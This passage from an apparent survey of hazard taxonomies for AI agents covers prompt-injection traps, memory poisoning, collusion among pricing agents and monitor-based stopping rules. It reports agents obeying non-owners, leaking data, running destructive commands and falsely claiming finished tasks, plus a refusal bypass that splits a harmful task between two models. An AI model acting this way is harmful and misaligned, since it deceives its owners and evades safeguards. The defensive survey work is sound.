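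The best-known list comes from OWASP, an open-source community that works on software security. OWASP (2025) released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December, with input from more than 100 researchers and practitioners. The entries are agent goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents.

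No single rule divides these entries. Goal hijack is something an attacker does to an agent, the supply chain is a place where problems can enter, and a cascading failure is a way for them to spread. One attack could involve all three, so this is the kind of flat list that *Agent DoG* criticises. The criticism matters less for a top ten, which is meant to help people prioritise and leaves things out by design.

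The list rests on expert judgement, and OWASP describes it as globally peer-reviewed. Because the list is about security, most entries assume an attacker, but a cascading failure can start with an innocent mistake, and an agent can go rogue without being attacked. OWASP's earlier top ten, for applications built on language models, also had some entries that don't require an attacker. Sotiropoulos lists "excessive agency", "misinformation" and "unbounded consumption" among them.

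The new list also comes with a principle, "least agency", that applies whether or not there is an attacker. Aikido, a security company, explains it as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. The restricted account in the disk survey is an example.

### Hostile content, sorted by its target

*AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) contains the most detailed taxonomy of the environment itself, but it covers only the hostile part. It defines a trap as content that someone has placed in a web page or other digital resource to misdirect or exploit an agent, and sorts traps into six types by what each one acts on.

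| Type of trap | What it acts on | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Instructions that an agent reads but people don't see, for instance in a page's code or in an image |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Slanted wording, harmful requests presented as tests or lessons, or repeated claims about a model's personality |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False entries in a knowledge base, in the agent's stored memories, or in the examples it learns from |
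| Behavioural control | Action | Text that overrides safety training, gets the agent to send out private data, or has it start helper agents that serve the attacker |
| Systemic | Many agents at once | Signals or fake identities that push a group of agents towards a harmful outcome |
| Human-in-the-loop | The human supervisor | Output from the agent that exploits the supervisor's biases |

The evidence is strongest for content injection and some kinds of behavioural control. Franklin and colleagues cite a study of 280 web pages in which instructions hidden in the page's code changed a model's summary in 15% to 29% of cases, depending on the model. On the WASP benchmark, simple planted instructions at least partly diverted agents in up to 86% of scenarios, though the attackers achieved their full goal far less often. The difference matters for estimating risk because an agent that starts to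 obey and then stops may have done no damage.

One study of attacks that steal data reported success rates above 80% for five agents, while another that used tasks modelled on banking reported about 20% on average. The difference probably reflects the test set-ups as much as the danger. In a study of attacks on memory, attackers succeeded more than 80% of the time after altering only a tiny share of an agent's stored data. Altered data can remain after the session ends, so a survey should include stored memories as well as incoming messages.

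Franklin and colleagues describe the last two types, systemic and human-in-the-loop traps, as more theoretical. They expect these to emerge as more agents trade and work together. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI* quotes a stronger claim Franklin made on X, that "every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks". The statements are compatible if a laboratory demonstration counts as proof of concept, but the paper is the better guide. Even within the better-studied types, it calls the evidence early for some subtypes, such as traps that make an agent start helper agents.

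Sorting by target works well for the first four types, which follow the order in which an agent perceives, reasons, remembers and acts. It doesn't fit the other two, since a crowd of agents and a human supervisor aren't parts of the agent. Franklin and colleagues also accept that the types overlap. For example, a hidden sentence that makes an agent send out a file is both content injection, because of how it is hidden, and behavioural control, because of what it does.

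The scheme sorts traps by the part of the agent that needs protecting, which makes sense for its purpose of organising research into defences. A surveyor can instead use its descriptions to list places where traps might be, including page code, images, emails, notifications, shared wikis, document stores, code repositories and the agent's own memory. For each of these that exists in the agent's environment, the surveyor can ask who is able to write there. On the design firm's server, this would identify the supplier's upload page, which was already in the survey, and might add a shared wiki or the agent's notes from earlier jobs.

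Some of the evidence Franklin and colleagues cite under semantic manipulation applies beyond the definition of a trap, because the effects can occur without anyone intending them. They cite research showing that models make worse use of information in the middle of a long text than at the beginning or end, and an experiment in which shopping agents chose less nutritious groceries after reading distressing stories. A long contract might have its most important clause in the middle, and an upsetting email might come from a customer who isn't trying to manipulate the agent.

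Franklin and colleagues deliberately leave such cases out. They note that the conflicts of interest behind systemic traps usually arise naturally, but consider only how an attacker could create them. They compare securing agents to making sure that driverless cars can recognise road signs that have been tampered with. The comparison is good, but a car also has to cope with a sign covered by a branch, and the paper has no category for the equivalent hazards to agents, which arise without an attacker.

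### Taxonomies that a computer can query

All these schemes are written for people to read. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) presents two ontologies in a formal language, so that a program can search a company's records for particular systems and risks. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) has 56 classes and 61 types of relation. The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) adds 402 narrower classes, including 118 purposes of AI use and 44 sources of risk.

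AIRO describes risk as a chain in which a risk source gives rise to a risk, the risk has a direct consequence, and the consequence has an impact on people, society or the natural environment. A control can act on any link. Hazards and threats are both types of risk source, so the ontology can represent the kinds of hazard a survey would find.

The main purpose is to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems. A program checks five facts to determine whether a system is likely to count as high-risk: its domain, its purpose, its capability, who uses it, and who is subject to it. Golpayegani and colleagues demonstrate the records with Proctify, an invented system that watches students through a webcam during online exams. Proctify is likely to be high-risk because its domain is education, its purpose is to detect prohibited behaviour, its capability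 is facial recognition, its users are instructors, and its subjects are students.

Other queries can produce the technical documentation that the Act requires or the details a company must register in an EU database. A company with many systems could also search for those with a recorded risk but no recorded control, which would be tedious to do by hand. The search would miss any risk that nobody had recorded.

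Neither ontology covers a system's surroundings in much detail. AIRO's nearest classes are the domain, such as education, and the "locality of use", such as publicly accessible spaces. VAIR's categories cover the technology, its uses, its risks, the people involved and the relevant documents, but they don't classify the environment where a system operates. The paper's Proctify record includes another person in the student's room, because the system would affect that person too. It also includes the risk that the system is less accurate for darker skin, but not the room's lighting, which could plausibly make that risk worse.

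A firm could extend the ontologies, which are free to modify. AIRO doesn't restrict what can have a risk, so an engineer could attach a risk to a folder or a storage account. The engineer would also have to supply classes for links, backups and scheduled jobs, which is the hard part. An automatic quality check also found that some classes in AIRO and VAIR are not declared disjoint. Golpayegani and colleagues left them that way because the classes can share members, but this makes false entries harder to catch, as in the valet-parking ontology.

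The evidence is mainly about usefulness. Golpayegani and colleagues modelled three cases: Proctify, Uber's facial check on its drivers, and VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of repeated domestic violence. They also examined works that cite AIRO or VAIR, and found that 22 of 63 had reused AIRO and 8 of 58 had reused VAIR. They say that an exhaustive taxonomy was not practical.

### Where an ordinary hazard would go

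Side by side, the schemes look like this:

| Scheme | What it classifies | Rule for dividing | Overlap | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiOSWorld | Causes, with some places | Environment by lure, user by application | Dangerous files can fall under either | 492 tasks, ten models from 2024–25 |
| JANUS | Causes and behaviour | Where harm first emerges | Heavy among the environmental categories | Simulated runs |
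| AgentDoG | Causes, behaviour and harms | Three separate axes | Some within and between axes | A benchmark built around the taxonomy |
| MirrorGuard's map | Harms and behaviour, by application | Eight risk types against six domains | Possible, as one act can do several harms | 1,288 tasks written by a language model |
| OWASP top ten | A mixture | Experts' priorities | Considerable | Expert judgement and review |
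| AI Agent Traps | Attacks | What the attack acts on | Acknowledged by its authors | Published studies, fewer for the last two types |
| AIRO and VAIR | Systems, uses and risks | Legal and standards terms | Allowed by design | Three cases and reuse by others |

The table suggests that most schemes classify attacks, mistakes or harms, and that few classify ordinary features of the environment that are dangerous without an attacker. The category counts in RiOSWorld, JANUS and AgentDoG support this. Together they have 17 categories for dangers in the environment or in tools, and 13 of these describe deception or tampering. Two, CAPTCHAs and unreliable information, clearly apply when nobody is hostile. The other two, advertisements and tools with undisclosed flaws, could belong to either group.

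The schemes would classify the same ordinary hazards differently. The disk survey had three: a link to a client's live files, a backup that looked like a duplicate, and a price list that a billing job still used. In JANUS, the link and the backup would count as incorrect assumptions by the agent, and the price list as a planning failure. In AgentDoG, the link might count as incomplete information, but the backup and the price list would be failures inside the agent. In RiOSWorld, all three would probably fall under the user's file operations, if anywhere.

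The schemes therefore include ordinary hazards but record them as mistakes by the agent or the user. This is reasonable for someone training a model, because a habit of checking before deleting would prevent all three accidents. It is less helpful to a surveyor, because "incorrect assumption" has the same limitation as the failure guide words in the Bristol team's first sessions.

This pattern is tentative. Seven schemes are a small sample, and they aren't independent. Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory worked on RiOSWorld, AgentDoG and JANUS, and Zhang and colleagues designed MirrorGuard to cover the risks in RiOSWorld. OWASP and the DeepMind researchers set out to study security, so they naturally concentrated on attackers. Lists of ordinary hazards may well exist in places that AI researchers seldom look, such as manuals for system administrators.

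A firm can still make good use of these schemes by putting them in different columns of one worksheet. The survey's own questions about links, copies and scheduled jobs would supply the objects, and *AI Agent Traps* would add places where strangers can write. AgentDoG's failure modes would serve as guide words for what the agent might do wrong with each object, and its harms would serve as a checklist for the consequences.

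Applying these categories to the accounts backup reveals hazards that were missing from the original worksheet row. Under "procedural deviation or inaction", the agent might stop halfway through moving the backup and leave an incomplete copy that still looks usable. Under "inefficient or wasteful execution", it might make a new safety copy every time it retries a failed step, and fill the disk it was supposed to clear.

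## Markets, online communities and other agents

In a market or an online community, most of what surrounds an agent is people and other programs with their own aims, and they adjust to what the agent does. A rival seller may react while an agent examines it, unlike the design firm's backup, which stays the same. If a surveyor records a competitor's price on Monday, the competitor may have changed it by Tuesday in response to the agent's own pricing.

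ESHA has a class for things that behave purposefully, and it prompts analysts to list them one by one, such as residents, cleaners and guide dogs. This approach works when the danger lies in a single encounter. But groups of agents also create risks that are, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), entirely absent when agents operate individually. Listing the participants does not identify those risks.

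### Twenty programs that are safe alone

In an invented market, a share trades at $100. Twenty investors each use a program that sells their whole holding if the price falls to a set level. The levels are $99, $98 and so on, down to $80. Each sale lowers the price by $1, because the seller must accept a lower offer to find a buyer.

An engineer who tests any one of these programs alone will find nothing wrong. When the price reaches the program's level, the program sells, the price drops by another dollar, and the investor avoids a larger loss. When all 20 are running, bad news that lowers the price to $99 triggers the first program. Its sale lowers the price to $98, which triggers the second, and so on until the last program sells at $80 and leaves the price at $79.

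Whether this happens depends on the drop *d* that each sale causes and the gap *g* between one program's level and the next. If *d* is at least as large as *g*, all 20 programs sell. If each sale lowers the price by only 50 cents, only the first program sells, and the price stops at $98.50. But if all 20 investors had bought the same program, set to sell at $99, they would push the price down to $89 even if each sale lowered it by only 50 cents.

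The quantity *g* depends on how the programs' selling levels compare with one another, and *d* depends on how many buyers are waiting, so a surveyor could describe each of the 20 programs correctly and still miss the hazard. Investors usually keep their selling levels secret, and the buyers can leave within minutes.

### The crash of May 6, 2010

The best-documented real case is the "flash crash" in the United States. Share indexes fell by more than 5% in five minutes and recovered almost all of the loss a few minutes later. Schapiro (2010), then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, reported in *Testimony on U.S. Equity Market Structure* that 326 individual securities lost more than 60% and that exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades, many of them at a penny a share or less.

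Gensler (2010), in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler*, summarised the official findings for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. The market was already nervous about European debt. At about 2:30 p.m., a large investor protecting a portfolio worth about $4.1 billion began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. An automated program handled the sale, with instructions to sell at 9% of trading volume and no minimum price or duration.

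Such a rule can go wrong in a panic. The program sells 900 contracts a minute if the market trades 10,000, and 4,500 if trading rises to 50,000. Heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers when the market is calm, but in a panic it may only mean that everyone wants to get out.

Other traders then spread the fall to the stock market through arbitrage, which on most days keeps related prices in line. They bought the cheap E-mini contracts and sold the matching shares, hoping to profit from the difference in price. The E-mini's price began to rise after a safety feature at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds. The shortage of buyers continued for many individual shares.

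Many people blamed the crash on high-frequency traders, firms whose programs place and cancel orders extremely quickly. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the E-mini's transaction records, found that these firms traded the same way on May 6 as on the three previous trading days, and concluded that they had not caused the crash. If that is right, a survey of their behaviour on May 5 would have found nothing unusual, because the change was in the market around them.

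The official account grew in 2016, when a court found that the British trader Navinder Singh Sarao had been *spoofing*, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel, to give a false impression of supply or demand. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program's fake sell orders that day made up 20% to 29% of the sell side of the order book, the exchange's list of open offers. The program modified its orders more than 81,000 times, but only 81 contracts traded.

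Sarao admitted that he had contributed to the imbalance between sell and buy orders, but how much this mattered is disputed. *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case*, a legal commentary, calls the claim that he caused the crash unsupported. His program's orders were gone by 2:40 p.m. New York time, before the worst falls in individual shares.

James Moser, who oversaw the CFTC's report on the 2010 crash, says in Treasury & Risk's *trading abuses go unpunished* (2015) that investigators had the entire order book but did not look for spoofing because they had not considered it. This is a good argument for guide words, since the investigators could have found the spoofer with the data they had, and a category for spoofing would have made them search for it.

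A surveyor could have recorded several of the relevant features the day before:

| Feature | Could a surveyor have recorded it on May 5? | What happened on May 6 |
|---|---|---|
| The futures exchange pauses trading after extreme moves | Yes, from its rules | The pause coincided with the E-mini's lowest point |
| No uniform pause for individual shares | Yes, from the exchanges' rules | Hundreds of securities kept falling |
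| Dealers may post token offers at absurd prices, such as a penny | Yes, from the exchanges' rules | Many of the cancelled trades used these offers |
| Arbitrage links futures to shares | Yes, as a general fact | It spread the fall |
| The CFTC sees account numbers but not who owns the accounts | Yes, from the CFTC | Staff had to identify traders by hand |
| A large sale is coming, with no lowest price | Only if the seller or broker disclosed it | It helped to push the E-mini down |
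| Some sell orders are fake | Only by searching the order book for them | They added to the imbalance |
| How many buyers will stay during a panic | No | Too few stayed |

This table benefits from hindsight. A surveyor on May 5 would also have listed many features that turned out not to matter, and might not have ranked the table's features above them. Still, the first remedies were changes to the market's rules. Within about six weeks, exchanges began to halt trading in a large company's shares when their price moved 10% in five minutes, and in November the SEC approved a ban on the token offers. Regulators could have made both changes without knowing who would start the next crash.

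### Three ways for a group to fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most thorough classification of such dangers. It excludes any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. It divides the rest into three failure modes, according to whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same goals.

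*Miscoordination* occurs when agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. To demonstrate it, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules that required them to pull over to the left. Either rule is safe if every driver follows it, but together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Copies without this training failed in two.

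*Conflict* occurs when agents have partly different goals and end up with an outcome that could have been better for one without being worse for any other. In GovSim, a test by Piatti and colleagues, groups of language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Of the fifteen models tested, even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

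*Collusion* is cooperation where people want competition. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing programs widely in 2017, and researchers found that profit margins rose by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across markets with more than one station. This is stronger evidence than a simulation because real drivers paid the higher prices, although the researchers had to infer collusion from the margins.

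All three failure modes are outcomes, so a surveyor can't record them beforehand. The two questions behind them are more useful. The setting usually shows whether agents are supposed to compete, and an agent's owner can say what its goal is, although the goals of other people's agents may be secret.

Hammond and colleagues list the flash crash under two of their risk factors but none of their three failure modes, because some disasters result from agents' weaknesses rather than from competent pursuit of their goals. Anyone who searched for hazards using only the failure modes might therefore miss a similar crash.

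### Seven risk factors and what a surveyor can see

The risk factors are the mechanisms that lead to failure. Hammond and colleagues say their seven factors are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. The last two columns below are an assessment of what each factor offers a surveyor.

| Risk factor | What it means | What a surveyor could record | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't | Who can see which data, and who can check a claim | What an agent is concealing |
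| Network effects | A small change in one agent or link alters the whole group | Who passes messages to whom, and which model each agent uses | How far an error will spread |
| Selection pressures | Training, users and developers favour some kinds of behaviour | How operators reward and replace agents | The habits that result |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another and produce loops or sudden shifts | Speed, pauses, and rules that depend on what others do | The point at which the group tips over |
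| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or can make believable threats | Contracts, reputation systems, permanent identities | Who will keep a promise or carry out a threat |
| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that no member has | Which abilities the agents could combine | The group's goals |
| Multi-agent security | Groups bring new kinds of attack and new weak points | Identity checks, who can join, what each member can do | The attackers' plans |

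Network effects are probably the easiest to survey. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each round they tested whether the same model could still answer factual questions about them. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. A surveyor can therefore count it as a hazard when a report passes through eight agents before anyone acts on it, even if each agent summarises well. The surveyor can also check which company's model each agent runs on, because agents built on the same model may share its flaws and fail together.

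Loops are harder because their parts belong to different owners. In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until both sellers' prices for a biology textbook reached about $24 million. Suppose one seller always charges *a* times the other's price, and the second charges *b* times the first's. Each round multiplies the price by *ab*, so it rises without limit whenever *ab* is greater than 1. A seller who undercuts slightly (*a* = 0.99) and a seller who charges a premium (*b* = 1.3) have both chosen sensible rules, but together they raise the price by nearly 29% a round. A $30 book would pass $24 million in 54 rounds. Anyone who knew both rules could find the problem by multiplying *a* and *b*, but each seller knows only its own rule. A seller can still record that its rule follows somebody else's price and has no upper limit.

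Security hazards may come from a combination of abilities. Hammond and colleagues describe a study in which attackers split a harmful programming task between a capable model that refuses dangerous requests and a weaker model that doesn't. Each model alone succeeded in at most 3% of attempts, but the pair succeeded in 43%. A surveyor who listed the two models separately might mark both as safe, one because it refuses and the other because it isn't capable enough.

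Emergent agency is the least useful risk factor to a surveyor. Hammond and colleagues call their discussion of it speculative, and it is the only risk factor for which they have no case study. Nobody can finish checking for it in advance, but it should stay on the list as a reason to keep watching a group of agents after it starts work.

### Where one economy leaks into another

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes markets of AI agents by their origin and permeability. People may have designed the economy intentionally, or it may have emerged as agents began to trade. Permeability is how easily events inside the agent economy affect the human one. Either origin can occur with any degree of permeability, and the default path is towards an unplanned, permeable economy.

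Permeability is the more useful of the two for a hazard survey, because it determines who could be hurt. The surveyor can record it as a list of channels through which money, goods, data or prices get out. Suppose some agents trade computing time for credits that have no value elsewhere. If the market crashes, the agents lose their credits, and the damage is largely limited to that loss. Once a website starts buying the credits for dollars, people can lose their savings in a crash, even though nothing inside the market has changed.

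A market's permeability, or how connected it is to the outside economy, can also change without anyone deciding that it should. A market stays sealed only if everyone refrains from connecting it, which is why *Virtual Agent Economies* treats permeability as a collective action problem. A surveyor therefore can't rely on the designer's word that the market is closed, and has to check for outside connections, such as a website.

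Price changes can spread from one market to another even where the institutions are separate. The E-mini and the shares in the S&P 500 traded on different markets with different regulators, but arbitrage linked their prices within minutes.

Whether a market was designed or emerged by accident matters mainly for the column on safety measures. Someone can probably add a pause or an identity check to a designed market, but there may be nobody to ask for one if the market emerged by accident.

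### Experiments with groups of agents

Economists have tested whether pricing agents collude without being told to. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes the concern as *autonomous algorithmic collusion*, in which learning programs set prices above the competitive level without anyone designing them to collude. Earlier studies had found this in simple programs that learned by trial and error. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices in simulated markets with a few sellers. The models quickly reached high prices and profits on their own.

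An invented example shows why sellers don't need a secret agreement to keep prices high. Two shops sell an item that costs them $6, and 100 customers a day will pay up to $10, buying from whichever shop is cheaper. If both charge $10, they split the customers and earn $200 each per day. A shop that cuts its price to $9.99 takes all the customers and earns $399 that day. But if its rival cuts its own price to $6 the next day, neither earns anything. After two days, the first shop has $399 instead of the $400 it would have earned by staying at $10, and it falls another $200 behind each day the price stays at $6.

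A shop that expects a price war will therefore leave its price alone. Fish and colleagues found that concern about price wars helped keep the models' prices high, and that small, innocuous-looking differences in the wording of the instructions substantially affected prices. This makes a surveyor's job harder, because the surveyor can read the instructions of the firm's own agent but not those of its competitors' agents, and might see nothing wrong with either.

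Agents can also collude without fixing prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), each agent chose how much of several products to sell, and the total supply determined the price. The agents divided the market among themselves. A regulator who watched only for matching prices could miss this.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes an open-source simulated market where some agents buy for consumers and others sell for businesses. The agents search, ask questions, negotiate and pay. Because the consumers and businesses are synthetic, researchers can measure how much the agents improve people's outcomes and how open the agents are to manipulation and bias. The paper concludes that both the agents and the market's mechanisms need more work.

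*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) uses a design better suited to testing a feature of the environment. Each agent makes one of three goods, losing 1 point for every unit it makes and gaining 3 points for every unit it consumes of the other two. When two agents swap one unit each, both end up 2 points ahead. Hoarding is wasteful because a fifth of all stock spoils every round, so ten units shrink to about five after three rounds. All the agents receive the same instruction to care only about their own total. The researchers then add or remove a description of a market mechanism, such as mediation, and change nothing else in the instructions. If trade holds up better with mediation, the mechanism is the likely reason, whereas a difference between two real markets could have many other explanations.

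Communities are messier than markets because members do more than trade. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira and colleagues gave agents email accounts, file systems, a command line, lasting memory and access to Discord. Twenty AI researchers then interacted with them for two weeks, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers. The paper describes 11 cases. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, gave away sensitive information, ran destructive commands and used up resources without limit. People could also exploit weaknesses in how the agents established identity.

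Two of the findings are particularly important for a survey. First, unsafe practices spread from one agent to another, so an agent's worksheet should include its neighbours even if they have no access to its files. Second, in several cases agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed they had not, and any agent that relies on such a report is acting on a false description of its environment.

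The study was exploratory and its participants were looking for failures, so it shows that these failures can happen in a realistic setting but not how often they would. Not all the flaws were social, since an agent could run a destructive command with no other agent present. Hammond and colleagues would leave that case out of a taxonomy of multi-agent risks, but a surveyor has to include it.

### Features that protect in one place and endanger in another

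The findings suggest recording, for any market or community, whether members are anonymous, how fast they act, how many use the same model, how the platform checks identities, and whether anything can stop the activity. A surveyor can often find these facts in the platform's rules or by asking its operator. The list covers accidents as well as the deliberate attacks on groups of agents that Franklin and colleagues call systemic traps.

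None of these features is dangerous in every environment, and shared models are the clearest example. Twenty investors with identical selling programs can ruin a market, but in the driving experiment, agents that shared a model nearly always cleared a path for the ambulance, and problems began when their training differed. A checklist that scored "many agents use the same model" as a hazard would therefore be wrong for the driving experiment, though right for the market.

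| Feature | Where it protects | Where it endangers |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | A support forum whose members fear exposure | A shop where a cheat can return under a new name |
| Speed | A market that needs buyers to step in quickly | A crash that outruns the people supervising it |
| Shared models | Drivers who must all pull over to the same side | Investors who all sell at the same signal |
| Strong identity checks | Sellers who earn a name for honesty | Extortionists who earn a name for carrying out threats |
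| Automatic pause | A futures market in free fall | An exchange that hospitals use to find urgent supplies |
| Public prices | Customers who compare shops | Rivals who watch for a price cut |

This is a strong objection to any list that gives each feature a fixed score, but a weaker one to recording the features at all. A survey of a care home should still include a baby gate that stops a robot from falling downstairs, even though the gate gets in the way during a fire. The surveyor can record the gate's presence in one column and its effect in another. If the firm moves its agent to a different market, it can reuse the facts that still hold, but it has to work out the effects again.

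The first question that Hammond and colleagues ask helps with the second column. Features that let agents predict or trust one another make cooperation easier, which reduces miscoordination and conflict but makes collusion more likely. A shared model is therefore probably a safeguard when people want the agents to cooperate, and probably a hazard when they want them to compete. This rule fails for the investors, who weren't trying to cooperate, so the surveyor also has to ask what happens if everybody does the same thing at once.

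The firm could answer that by running many copies of its agent together. Twenty copies of the selling program would reveal the crash in minutes, even if the firm didn't know what other investors use. But copies of the American driving agent would all pull over to the right and pass the test, so the firm should also test its agent with agents it did not build.

Public prices are harder to classify because they can help and harm in the same market at the same time. A petrol station's price board helps drivers find the cheapest fuel, but a pricing program at the station across the road can use the same price to match any cut before a driver has turned in. The board therefore needs two rows in the worksheet, one for each effect.

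## From a list of hazards to risk estimates and tests

A finished hazard worksheet can have dozens of rows, and a firm can rarely deal with all of them at once. It needs risk estimates to decide where to start, and tests to check whether its safeguards work. Estimates and tests that start from the worksheet will miss the hazards it omits. Some safety engineers therefore start from the losses they want to prevent.

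### Putting numbers on the worksheet

Kaplan and Garrick's triplets of scenario, probability and consequence suit a worksheet well, because each row already describes a scenario and the assessor only has to add pᵢ and xᵢ. If the consequences are in dollars and the probabilities are per year, the expected yearly loss for the whole list is:

expected loss = Σ pᵢxᵢ

The design firm with the full disk could calculate this for three of the hazards in its survey. The figures are invented.

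| Scenario | Chance per year | Loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent empties the link to live client files | 0.02 | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| The agent deletes a file the billing job needs | 0.1 | $3,000 | $300 |
| The agent obeys an outsider's document | 0.005 | $400,000 | $2,000 |
| Total | | | $3,300 |

On these figures, the firm should start with the outsider's document, although it is the least likely of the three to cause an accident. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is about 12%, and most of that comes from the billing job. A firm that ranked hazards by frequency would therefore start with the billing job, even though it is the cheapest of the three.

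Now suppose the surveyor overlooked the backup of the accounts, and the weekly tape doesn't include it. Each year there is a 2% chance that the agent deletes the backup as a duplicate and, if it does, a 5% chance that the original fails before anyone notices. The chance of both is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. The firm would lose its record of what clients owe, at a cost of $5,000,000, so the expected loss is $5,000 a year. This is more than the expected loss from the other three hazards combined, and it brings the total to $8,300 a year.

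The omission also distorts decisions about safeguards. Suppose the firm could keep the backup where the agent can't change it, for $2,000 a year. If the backup is missing from the list, this safeguard appears to prevent nothing, even though it is clearly worth buying. Once the backup is listed, the firm can see this without a precise probability, because the safeguard pays for itself if it removes the risk and the chance of the accident is above 2,000 ÷ 5,000,000, or one in 2,500 a year.

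The firm should keep the separate rows as well as the total. An expected loss of $5,000 a year could come from a laptop that breaks every year or from a small chance of losing $5,000,000. The firm can budget for the laptop, but it might not survive the larger loss. The rows also show which guess matters most. If the agent were ten times as likely to obey a hostile document, the expected loss from that hazard would be $20,000, and errors in the other figures would hardly matter.

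### Estimating in broad bands

Engineers have long used probabilistic risk assessment for nuclear plants and spacecraft, often by combining the known failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. They can't divide a neural network into parts like these. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) therefore has assessors work through a taxonomy of the AI system's characteristics and estimate the risks in broad bands.

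The taxonomy has five levels. The top level, TL0, has four categories:

- *Capabilities*: what the system can do.
- *Domain knowledge*: what it knows about risky subjects, such as biology or computer security.
- *Affordances*: the inputs, settings and surroundings that let it act.
- *Impact domains*: the people, institutions and ecosystems it could harm.

TL1 and TL2 divide these into groups and then individual aspects, such as access control. TL3 contains clusters of related hazards, and TL4 contains single hazards, such as a power grid failure caused by AI. Only TL0 to TL2 aim for full coverage, so assessors have to add their own system's hazards at TL3 and TL4. Harper and Caleb-Solly also expected their ontology to be complete at the top but have gaps further down.

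The taxonomy lists about 30 capabilities but only six affordances, the category that matters most for a survey of an agent's surroundings. The six are system cybersecurity, release process, tool accessibility, access control, speed and scale, and resource access. "Access control" would prompt the design firm to check the agent's account, but nothing on the list would prompt it to look for a backup or a link. The firm could fill this gap by adding the rows of its own survey at TL3 and TL4.

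Assessors then use three analyses to find scenarios:

- *Bottleneck analysis* raises one aspect to its highest plausible level while holding the others fixed. If the disk agent's account had an administrator's rights, for example, the agent could also delete the current client work on the second disk.
- *Competence-incompetence analysis* separates harm from doing something well from harm from doing it badly. An agent that finds a perfect duplicate and deletes it has been competent, and the firm has lost its backup. An agent that mistakes a link for a subfolder has been incompetent.
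- *Aspect interaction analysis* considers aspects in pairs. Wide access and high speed together mean that the agent could empty many folders before anyone noticed.

The six affordances form 15 pairs, which is manageable, but the number of combinations grows quickly with three or more aspects. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend covering these larger combinations by collecting known and imagined threats instead of going through them all.

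For each scenario, assessors choose one of nine likelihood levels and one of six severity levels. The highest likelihood level covers odds between 1:1 and 1:10, and the lowest covers odds of less than one in a trillion. Assessors can estimate the likelihood by splitting a scenario into steps and multiplying the chance of each step given the ones before it, as in the backup example. A table then converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9.

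The summary keeps the highest risk level in each group of aspects, so mild scenarios don't lower the score of a group that contains a severe one. But a group with ten moderate hazards gets the same score as a group with one. The workbook partly makes up for this with a grid that shows how many scenarios fall at each combination of likelihood and severity.

The severity scale is meant for harm to society. One example at the lowest level is a series of scams that steals about $20 million, four times the design firm's worst loss. The firm could use the procedure but would need its own scale, because nearly everything in its survey would get the lowest severity on this one.

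The evidence for the method is limited. Risk experts who reviewed it particularly liked how it breaks down scenarios. However, the workbook was an early version in its first user tests, and nobody had measured whether assessors who used it found more hazards or agreed more closely with each other. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the supplied categories and examples may anchor assessors, and that no current method fully deals with unknown unknowns.

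### What an agent's logs can settle

A firm that has used an agent for a year has records as well as opinions. *agent-risk* sets out how much those records establish about a planned change, such as a stricter safety rule or a new model. It specifies a risk problem in four parts:

𝓡 = (E, ℓ, K, C)

- *E* is what runs: the agent, any monitor or safety rule, the sandbox, anything shared with other agents, and signs that the agent is being tested.
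- *ℓ* is what counts as a loss.
- *K* is what the log records.
- *C* is the set of changes the organisation may make.

E and ℓ serve the same purpose as Kaplan and Garrick's triplets, while K and C have no counterpart in them. The organisation has to supply all four, and a survey of the environment would help it describe E.

The method replays old runs to see where a new rule would have made a difference. Suppose a monitor scored an agent's four commands 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30 for riskiness, and the firm is considering a rule that stops the agent at any score above 0.94. The rule would have stopped the agent at the third command, in time to prevent damage from the fourth but not from the second. A log that records only whether damage occurred can't distinguish these cases. In one test on 300 runs, logs that recorded the timing of each harm let the researchers certify a harm rate of at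 most 6.4% under a rule like this. Without the timing, the lowest limit they could certify was 15.9%.

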